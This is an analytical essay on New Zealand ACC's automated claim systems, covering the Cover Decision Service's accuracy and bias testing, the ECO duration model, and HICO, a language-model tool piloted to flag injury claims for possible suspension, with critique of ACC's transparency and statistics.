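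Many of these declines were not model errors. For example, a doctor might have changed the diagnosis months later. ACC wrote that true errors were "only a small percentage" of the declines, but in its own review the share was 36%. An expert examined 329 claims that ACC had declined but the model would have accepted, and judged that 119 were correct declines that the model had missed. Another 200 did not belong in the test, mostly because other rules would have caught them or because new information had arrived later. If about 36% of the 409 declines were also true errors, the model would have wrongly accepted around 150 of 115,558 diagnoses, which is still only about 0.13%.

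The expert thought ACC should have accepted the remaining ten claims. The sample was small and included only claims that the model rated favourably, so it cannot give a general rate of wrongful declines. But it does show that some of the decisions used to train the model were wrong.

### The bias tests

ACC left ethnicity and gender out of the models and then compared results between groups. In the past data, ACC had accepted 97.6% of claims from Europeans and 97.0% from Māori. It called the differences between groups "minor". Māori claims were about a quarter more likely to be declined (3.0% against 2.4%), or six more declines per thousand claims. With this much data, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

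These unadjusted rates can show that outcomes differed, but not why, because they do not allow for differences between the claims. Māori claimants might have had more injuries of kinds that ACC seldom covers, their providers might have filled in forms badly, or staff might have treated similar claims differently. Equal rates would not have ruled out unfair treatment either, because a group with stronger claims should have a higher acceptance rate. A better test would compare claims with the same diagnosis, delay and quality of information, and check how often the system referred valid claims from each group to staff.

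The gap in the model's own results was smaller, at 97.7% for Europeans and 97.5% for Māori. But it is unclear what these figures measure. ACC described them as the share of claims accepted automatically but also as "modelled scores", and the column is headed "historically accepted". If they are average scores, the two groups could still differ in how many of their claims fall just below the threshold.

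ACC also reported "no observable correlation" between the model's variables and ethnicity or gender, but its internal review a year later casts doubt on this. The system was accepting 92% of claims from Asian people, against about 90% for other groups, apparently because Asian claimants lodged relatively fewer claims for hernias, sunburn, alcohol and other conditions that ACC usually declines. Diagnosis, by far the most important variable, therefore varied with ethnicity.

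### Deloitte's review and Forster's objections

In June 2018, three months before the launch, the consulting firm Deloitte reported on tests it had run for ACC. According to its report, *Model Test Procedures* (2018), Deloitte examined how ACC had developed the models and prepared the data, and checked a sample of claims against the business rules. ACC had resolved every issue Deloitte raised, although in some cases this meant promising a fix in the live version or deciding that the issue was immaterial.

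Deloitte tested only a prototype, because the live version was unfinished. It did not review the formulas or check the data against source documents, and it gave "no assurance on the Model outputs". It also said ACC should consider more testing before the launch. Deloitte did the limited job it had agreed to do, but its report does not support ACC's public claim to have sought "external expert advice that our new process is accurate". ACC published the report alongside that claim.

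Warren Forster, the lawyer who had criticised ECO the year before, wanted more work done on the system before ACC introduced it nationwide. In the Otago Daily Times' *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process*, he credited ACC with testing its model but said it had not been fully open about the modelling or taken proper account of human rights and ethics. He also believed ACC's data on declined claims was inaccurate, and doubted that claimants had consented to its use. New Zealand Doctor's *OK computer?* reported his view that bad data would cause the system to fail claimants.

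The ten mistaken declines in the expert review lend some support to his point about data. ACC makes two different arguments about consent in its documents. The technical summary says that ACC "has consent to use all the data", because people sign the claim form. The *Privacy Impact Assessment* relies mainly on an exception for statistical work that does not identify anyone, and concludes that ACC had no duty to tell past claimants about this use of their records. The second argument is stronger, since people who signed a form in 2010 could hardly have had this model in mind. It answers the legal objection, but by relying on it ACC largely concedes that it had not asked claimants about this use.

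ACC argued that automatic approval would give people with simple claims quicker answers and leave staff more time for difficult ones. Its spokesman, James Funnell, said the system was for "simple and obvious" injuries such as cuts and broken bones, and that testing had satisfied ACC that the results were unbiased. ACC had also kept the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission informed, and said a University of Otago law and technology centre had responded positively. It published the technical summary, the privacy assessment and Deloitte's report before the launch, which was a clear improvement on its handling of ECO.

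ACC also thought that mistakes would do little harm. If the system wrongly accepted a claim, ACC would usually lose a small sum. If it referred a claim to staff that it could have accepted, the claimant would wait about a day longer. Staff who handled referred claims would not see the scores, so a low score could not sway them. They would still know that the system had not approved the claim, which would hint at a low score.

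### Performance since the launch

ACC's internal review of October 2019, released with its *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), reported that ACC automated 1.18 million claims in the first year. ACC approved 65% of claims within an hour of lodgement, up from under 20%.

The average time for a simple approval fell only slightly, from 14 hours to about 12.5. If these figures all cover the same claims, the slower 35% must have taken about 35 hours on average, while the slower claims before the launch had averaged at most 17.5. The slower group's average could have risen without any particular claim taking longer, because the easy claims had left that group. ACC had expected referral to cause no significant delay, and these figures do not show whether that proved true.

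ACC began cautiously, with a threshold that automatically accepted about 70% of non-specialist claims. The rest created so much work for the cover teams that ACC lowered the threshold after four weeks, and again in early 2019 to reach 90%. The privacy assessment had described an eventual goal of up to 80%. Even at 90%, only about 60% of all claims went from lodgement to a cover decision without human involvement, because staff often had to fix missing or conflicting details first.

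Staff checked about 650 accepted claims a week for wrong acceptances. If a checker doubted a claim, a cover assessor reviewed it, and ACC counted it as a false positive if the assessor declined it. By October 2019, staff had found seven false positives in about 37,000 checks, or 0.02%. In most of them, the accident description did not include an event that could have caused the injury. Nicholson Consulting had advised ACC to rebuild the models if the count passed 30 in 20,000 checks, and the highest such count by then was five.

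This result is very good, perhaps suspiciously so. At the true error rate the 2018 tests suggest, checkers would have found about 50 errors in 37,000 checks. ACC had improved the model in the meantime, for instance by adding "yawn" to the key words after finding claims for injuries with no outside cause. It also used stricter thresholds in the first few months. The checkers may also have missed errors that the 2018 expert would have caught.

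A 2023 version of ACC's staff instructions, *Complete cover decision QA check*, applies the check to claims that score just above the threshold, where mistakes are most likely. If ACC chose claims the same way in 2019, the low count is more impressive than it would be for a random sample. But such a check would miss claims that scored below the threshold and were approved because they were cheap.

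The checks don't measure how often ACC wrongly declined claims, because staff checked only claims the system had accepted. If the system referred a valid claim to an assessor who then declined it, that claim never entered the sample, and the false positive rate would be 0.02% however many such mistakes assessors made. To find them, ACC would need someone independent to review a sample of declined claims.

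Claims referred to staff may be wrongly declined, because they face demands that automatically accepted claims do not. Under the 2023 procedure that ACC released, staff may ask for medical records, and must decline a claim if the claimant or provider cannot supply the information. They normally have 21 days to decide a straightforward claim, with extensions available. Under a later procedure in ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2025), staff are told to decide before the deadline with whatever information they have, because a person automatically has cover for an injury if ACC misses it. Data that ACC released in 2026 lists "Cover Timeframes Expired" as a reason for declining claims. Some claims declined for this reason may have been valid but badly documented.

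ACC uses a separate set of models to convert the free text on claim forms into categories such as cause and sport for its injury statistics, and these worked less well. One model treated "bit" as a form of "bite" and recorded people hit by a "bit of" something as having been injured by animals. ACC changed 31 of 229 models in 2019 after the new categories disrupted its estimates of how well injury prevention programmes worked. In 2018 it had said this coding played no part in cover decisions, but a 2022 document in the same release says it helps inform them.

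In December 2020 another internal review found that the Cover Decision Service remained accurate, with false positives "far below" the level that would require a rebuild. ACC had raised the target for automatic acceptance to 95% during the Covid-19 lockdown, lowered it to 93% afterwards and then returned it to 95%. The 2018 table only covered targets up to 90%, and the error rate among added diagnoses was already doubling with each step by then. The reviewers advised against lowering the probability threshold further and warned that accepting more complex claims would let more expensive ones through.

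More recent figures are too general to show how well the models work. In January 2025 ACC said it accepted about 97% of claims, most of them automatically. In its section on non-complicated claims, ACC's *Injury claim statistics* gives an acceptance rate of 99% for 2025 and reports that ACC decided 98% of these claims within a week. Neither source gives an error rate. ACC's *March 2026 Quarterly Performance Report* reports that 93% of formal reviews ended in ACC's favour or were resolved before a hearing, but that figure covers many kinds of disputes and leaves out people who never asked for a review.

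### The legal basis for automatic decisions

The *Privacy Impact Assessment* explains why ACC may use people's information in the models, but it does not identify a law that allows a computer to make the cover decision. The *Accident Compensation Act 2001* refers to the process that "the Corporation must follow in deciding claims". ACC could argue that it still makes the decision, through rules and thresholds that its staff set.

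The welfare system takes a more explicit approach to automated decisions. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026) explains that existing law allowed the Ministry of Social Development to automate decisions only in limited ways, and that a new bill would widen this power from 1 July 2026. According to Crimp's *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*, the bill would let the ministry approve an "automated electronic system" to make "any decision". This shows that Parliament has treated automated decisions as something to authorise, though it does not prove that ACC needs a similar power, especially for a system that only approves claims.

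Claimants have little reason to challenge an automatic acceptance. Employers sometimes do, and ACC's procedures give them the right to seek a review when ACC accepts a work injury claim. Courts may also examine how such systems operate. *Automation under review*, by the law firm Simpson Grierson, discusses a Court of Appeal case about case management software and concludes that calling a step "mechanical" will not necessarily protect it from judicial review.

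## How has ACC governed its models since 2018, and what has the HICO tool tested?

Courts see only the cases that people bring, so ACC has done most of the checking of its models itself. Its 2018 submission to the government review described privacy assessments, an ethics panel, external reviews, regular monitoring, and a planned model governance group. ACC was still using the assessments and the panel in 2025. It also monitored the Cover Decision Service. Deloitte carried out the 2018 review, but the 2019 and 2020 reviews were internal. It is less clear what became of the governance group, but its work may have passed to the Information Governance Group and the Generative AI Working Group, which ACC was relying on by March 2025.

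In August 2023, ACC approved a policy on generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and set a review for six months later, according to ACC's *Documents relating to the algorithm charter of Aotearoa*. The policy commits ACC to being "transparent about all Generative AI usage" and to keeping people in charge throughout.

The best public example of these controls at work is ACC's (2025) privacy assessment of Agent Copilot, a tool that transcribes phone calls and drafts summaries for staff to check. The ethics panel advised that a notice on ACC's website would not amount to consent, and suggested a message at the start of each call. It also worried that staff might use less judgement if they knew a summary was coming. The panel's advice was not binding, and the business area that wanted the tool and was responsible for it decided not to tell callers. ACC estimated that telling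 them would have cut the risk of failing to be transparent from "medium" to "minor – rare".

In the same discussion, the panel pointed out that the Algorithm Charter requires transparency, but callers still did not get their message. ACC had signed the charter by March 2025. The charter's six commitments cover transparency, partnership, people, data, human oversight, and privacy, ethics and human rights. ACC applies them "as guided by risk ratings", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. Gavaghan and colleagues had proposed a regulator that could refuse permission, but the charter includes nothing like that power.

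ACC has also published a transparency statement and a transparency report for 2020. Its web page *How we use claim information*, last updated in August 2023, still linked to the 2020 report. The page listed finding claims likely to need extra help as a future plan, although staff had been using ECO for that since 2014. ACC has published privacy assessments for at least two generative AI tools, Agent Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot (*Privacy Impact Assessment M365 Copilot*). But in May 2026 it was long overdue in answering a request for all its documents on buying, using and governing AI.

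### The 2022 refusal

In April 2022 someone asked for the business rules and documentation behind every statistical model ACC used on claims. ACC (2022) refused the following month because answering would take "substantial collation or research". It considered taking longer or charging a fee, but decided that the work would interfere unreasonably with its staff's duties. The refusal suggests that ACC did not keep its model documentation in one place, which is surprising for an agency that had planned a model governance group.

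ACC released a good deal of information, including an April 2022 guide to the models that route accepted claims. One model estimated the chance that an earner would need weekly compensation within 28 days of lodging a claim. Another estimated the chance that someone without paid work would need social rehabilitation within six months. ECO was a Cox model, and ACC treated any claim that ran past 182 days as still open at day 182, which explains the range of the dial that staff saw. ACC counted a claim as closed, or the person as back at work, after 35 days without a payment, even if the payments had stopped because ACC suspended them and the person had not recovered.

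ACC wrote in the guide that case managers cannot change the rate at which someone receives weekly compensation, "but they can influence the time they are being paid for". It called a measure of duration "critical to managing ACC's future levy trajectory". In the 2017 argument, Maclaurin had wondered whether ECO was really a cost-saving device. By ACC's own account, saving money was at least part of ECO's purpose.

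ACC also disclosed that it cut every ECO prediction by 5% to encourage quicker service and better return-to-work results. A forecast of 60 days would appear as 57, and if the original forecasts were accurate, more ordinary recoveries would look late. Some claimants could also have missed out on a dedicated case owner, because a long forecast was one way to qualify for one. ACC gave no date for this decision. If ACC was already making the cut by 2018, the practice is hard to reconcile with the statement in one of its two drafts for the government that ECO was not used to "expedite a client's recovery plan".

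### How HICO selects claims

HICO (Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes) draws on much more of a person's file than ECO, which used the claim form and the person's claim history. Bradley (2026) described the tool for RNZ in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, using internal papers that ACC had released under the Official Information Act. HICO runs Claude Sonnet 3.5, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, inside ACC's cloud data platform. It processes medical notes, letters to and from health providers, high-tech imaging, and transcripts of "recovery check-in" conversations between claimants and case managers.

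ACC began a trial in October 2025. It chose people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days, had undergone a high-tech scan in the previous six months, and held a current medical certificate showing they would remain unfit for work. It excluded complex and severe injuries, sensitive claims, and injuries from surgical mesh or childbirth.

The model gave each claim one of three labels: "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". A "suspend" label automatically alerted a case manager, who had to treat the alert as high priority and review the claim within 72 hours. The case manager could then refer the claim to a clinical advisor, a health professional who gives ACC staff medical opinions. According to the papers Bradley obtained, the aim was to find claims "that can be suspended quickly by the clinical advisors". ACC also wanted a larger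 percentage of decisions under section 117 of the Accident Compensation Act, which allows it to suspend entitlements.

None of the labels was for a claimant who needed more treatment. ACC told Bradley that a review could end in extra rehabilitation or financial support, but a case manager would have had to spot that need in a file the model had marked for suspension. The wording of the referral form also favoured suspension. On it, ACC asked case managers "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which assumes that the two are unrelated. ACC's question for the clinical advisor was more neutral, asking whether the clinical information supported a link between the symptoms and the injury.

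Gavaghan and colleagues had suggested that staff form a view before seeing a model's output. Staff using HICO cannot do this, because its output is the reason they open the file. With the Cover Decision Service, by contrast, ACC had hidden the scores from staff.

### What the trial measured

ACC tested three versions. The first flagged about 80% of claims for possible suspension, but staff who checked them judged that most were false positives and should continue. The second flagged far fewer. ACC settled on the third, which flagged about half and which it called more "balanced". These large differences show how much the result depended on ACC's instructions and selection criteria.

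When staff reviewed claims without the tool, clinical advisors recommended suspension in about 15% of cases. With HICO the figure rose to 23.5%. Suppose the 15% came from reviewing every claim in the target group, so that advisors would recommend suspending 15 claims out of 100. If a tool flagged 50 of the 100 at random, the expected suspension rate among them would still be 15%. A perfect tool would include all 15 in its 50, for a rate of 30%. On this assumption, HICO's rate is a little over halfway between the two, and it would find about 12 of the 15 while staff read only half of the files.

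Staff may have picked the claims they reviewed by hand, which could have skewed the comparison. Bradley also gives the percentages without sample sizes. A gap of 8.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance if each group had 100 claims, but almost certainly would not be if each had 1,000.

Even a larger sample could not have shown that the suspensions were correct, because the trial compared the model with clinical advisors' recommendations, which could have been wrong. The tool could also have influenced those recommendations if advisors knew where a referral came from or had read the case manager's reasons for doubting the claim. A better trial would have mixed flagged claims with unflagged ones, hidden which were flagged, and asked doctors outside ACC to judge both.

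The claims in the trial were medically ambiguous. When a sprain keeps someone off work for months, the sprain may have healed and an unrelated condition may be the cause, or the original injury may have been more serious than a sprain. In RNZ's *ACC's use of AI to help decide who gets help shocks advocate* (2025), Warren Forster, the ACC lawyer, gave the examples of a prolapsed disc and a torn tendon that a doctor had missed. The file can look the same in both cases, with a minor diagnosis, a long absence and a scan, but an unrelated condition may justify suspending payments, while a missed injury calls for treatment.

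Follow-up information could help to separate them, but ACC collects little of it. RNZ (2025) reported that ACC ran surveys on work-readiness but did not systematically track what happened to people who left the scheme. ACC's chief executive, Megan Main, said its role was to support people, "not to make sure someone has a job to go to". That fairly describes the limits of an insurer's duty, but without follow-up ACC cannot tell how many of its suspensions were mistakes.

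ACC's own analysis found that HICO treated people fairly across gender, age and ethnicity, but some age bands had too few people to be certain. ACC planned a fuller assessment once it had more cases. It also listed the risks of wider use: the model could invent facts or become less accurate over time, staff could rely on it too much, and outcomes for Māori could be inequitable. ACC admitted that it had not clearly explained to staff how it was using the tool, and recommended making more information public.

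### HICO and ACC's promises of 2018

ACC withheld the prompts, the written instructions for what the model should look for, to prevent "improper gain or improper advantage". This concern has some merit, since a person who knew the exact wording might shape a medical certificate to suit it. But the prompts are HICO's closest equivalent to the lists of factors that ACC published for its older models. Without them, a claimant cannot tell whether ACC instructed the model to treat, say, signs of wear on a scan as grounds for suspension.

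ACC said in 2018 that it avoided "black boxes", but it has moved away from that promise with a language model, which is harder to explain because it has no table of weights like the Cover Decision Service's. The model can write out reasons for a label, but they may not be the ones that produced it.

ACC's other assurance, that no algorithm could "generate an adverse decision", has held up better. Deputy chief executive Michael Dreyer told Bradley that any recommendation for suspension "is an action taken by a case manager". That is true of the formal decision, but Dreyer's broader claim that HICO did not recommend suspension is hard to reconcile with a trial in which "suspend" was one of its three possible answers. HICO's screening also seems to go against ACC's stated intention to keep machine learning out of automated processes that could harm clients, unless ACC meant only processes in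 which no human makes the final decision.

### Cost-cutting or better targeting?

ACC rolled HICO out in June 2026. It still screens only minor injuries, but now starts after 50 days on weekly compensation instead of 70.

Forster believes the tool is part of a drive to cut costs. "ACC is effectively selecting people to exit," he said, according to News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of the RNZ investigation. He thought human control of the final decision was an important safeguard, but he also thought ACC could have used the technology to find missed diagnoses. Most of the people he had represented after recent suspensions had won their payments back with medical evidence, sometimes after months. Some suspensions were therefore wrong, but his clients' results don't give an overall error rate, because people who hire a lawyer probably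 have stronger cases than most.

There is good evidence of financial pressure. The minister had told ACC to reduce the number of people on compensation for more than a year, which had reached a record of about 25,000 by November 2025. ACC had set itself a target of 11,675 exits in the year to June 2026. Its *Turnaround plan 2025 26* included actions for clients at risk of entering this long-term group and for those "no longer eligible". HICO was suited to the first group, because its trial covered people who had not yet passed a year on compensation. News Wire's *ACC suspension letters near 70,000 this year, four times the 2021 total* (2026) quotes the minister, Scott Simpson, as saying in August 2026 that the policy "isn't about reducing support for people who genuinely need it".

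Michael Frampton, the deputy chief executive for service delivery, rejected Forster's charge in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026). He said ACC had always reviewed active claims and HICO was "just a more efficient way" to find them. He added that people still made every decision, claimants could seek a review, and ACC had more staff working one-to-one with injured people than ever before. A year earlier, a month into the trial, he had told RNZ that ACC was using AI to find clients who might benefit from a review, to make sure they had "the right support". That account was very partial, because the trial was designed to increase suspensions.

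Frampton's strongest evidence was that half of the roughly 2,100 claims HICO had flagged saw no change, so staff were evidently not automatically approving the model's suggestions. In the other half, ACC had increased, modified or suspended entitlements, but he could not say how many claims had each outcome. If the trial's 23.5% suspension rate carried over, ACC would have suspended entitlements in about 500 claims. The true number could be anywhere from a handful to about 1,060.

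Bradley gives the number of claims HICO flagged as both 2,117 and 2,177, probably because someone mistyped a digit. ACC called the tool "fully operational", but Walton reported a week later that ACC was using it on a trial basis. ACC compared the flagged claims with the more than two million claims it receives each year, most of which never involve weekly compensation. Frampton's comparison with 105,000 new weekly compensation claims was fairer, and by that measure HICO had flagged about 2% in half a year.

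Forster also said that thousands of people might not know that AI had played a part in their suspension. "Thousands" is too high for the period since June, because only about 1,060 flagged claims changed in any way. But ACC's own recommendation to publish more supports his complaint about secrecy. In May 2026, seven months after the trial began, ACC's public statement *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* still gave shorter call waiting times as an example of the benefits. Ministers, the Privacy Commissioner and the Ombudsman do not appear to have responded publicly to the dispute by early December 2026, when a caretaker government was in office after the November election.

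### The rise in suspension letters

Bradley noted that letters suspending people's entitlements had increased substantially as ACC rolled out HICO. Figures ACC gave RNZ show a steep rise, but most of it has little to do with the tool.

| Period | Suspension letters | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17,310 | about 1,440 |
| 2024 | 26,305 | about 2,190 |
| 2025 | 54,139 | about 4,510 |
| January to October 2026 | 68,147 | about 6,810 |

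The number of letters more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, before HICO's rollout and mostly before its trial. If all of the roughly 1,060 changed claims ended in suspension and each produced one letter, HICO would account for about 1.6% of the letters in 2026. At its 2025 rate, ACC would have sent about 45,000 letters in those ten months, roughly 23,000 fewer than it did. HICO could account for at most about one in twenty of those extra letters.

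Frampton told Walton that ACC sends the letters for several reasons. A person gets one when they qualify for the state pension, or when ACC decides that the injury is no longer what keeps them from working. More recently, ACC had also begun sending one when a medical certificate expired and it had made a final payment. Many of those people may have gone back to work. At the 2026 rate, ACC would send about 82,000 letters a year, or nearly four for every five new weekly compensation claims, which looks more like routine paperwork than a dispute over each person's eligibility. Forster's description of 85,000 people "thrown on the scrapheap" therefore goes further than the letters can support.

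He may still be right that ACC has become stricter. The share of claims it declined rose from 2.21% in 2023/24 to 2.54% in 2025/26, and the number of decisions going to independent review almost doubled, according to figures from The Post that News Wire repeated. ACC could settle much of the argument by publishing how many letters it sent for each reason.
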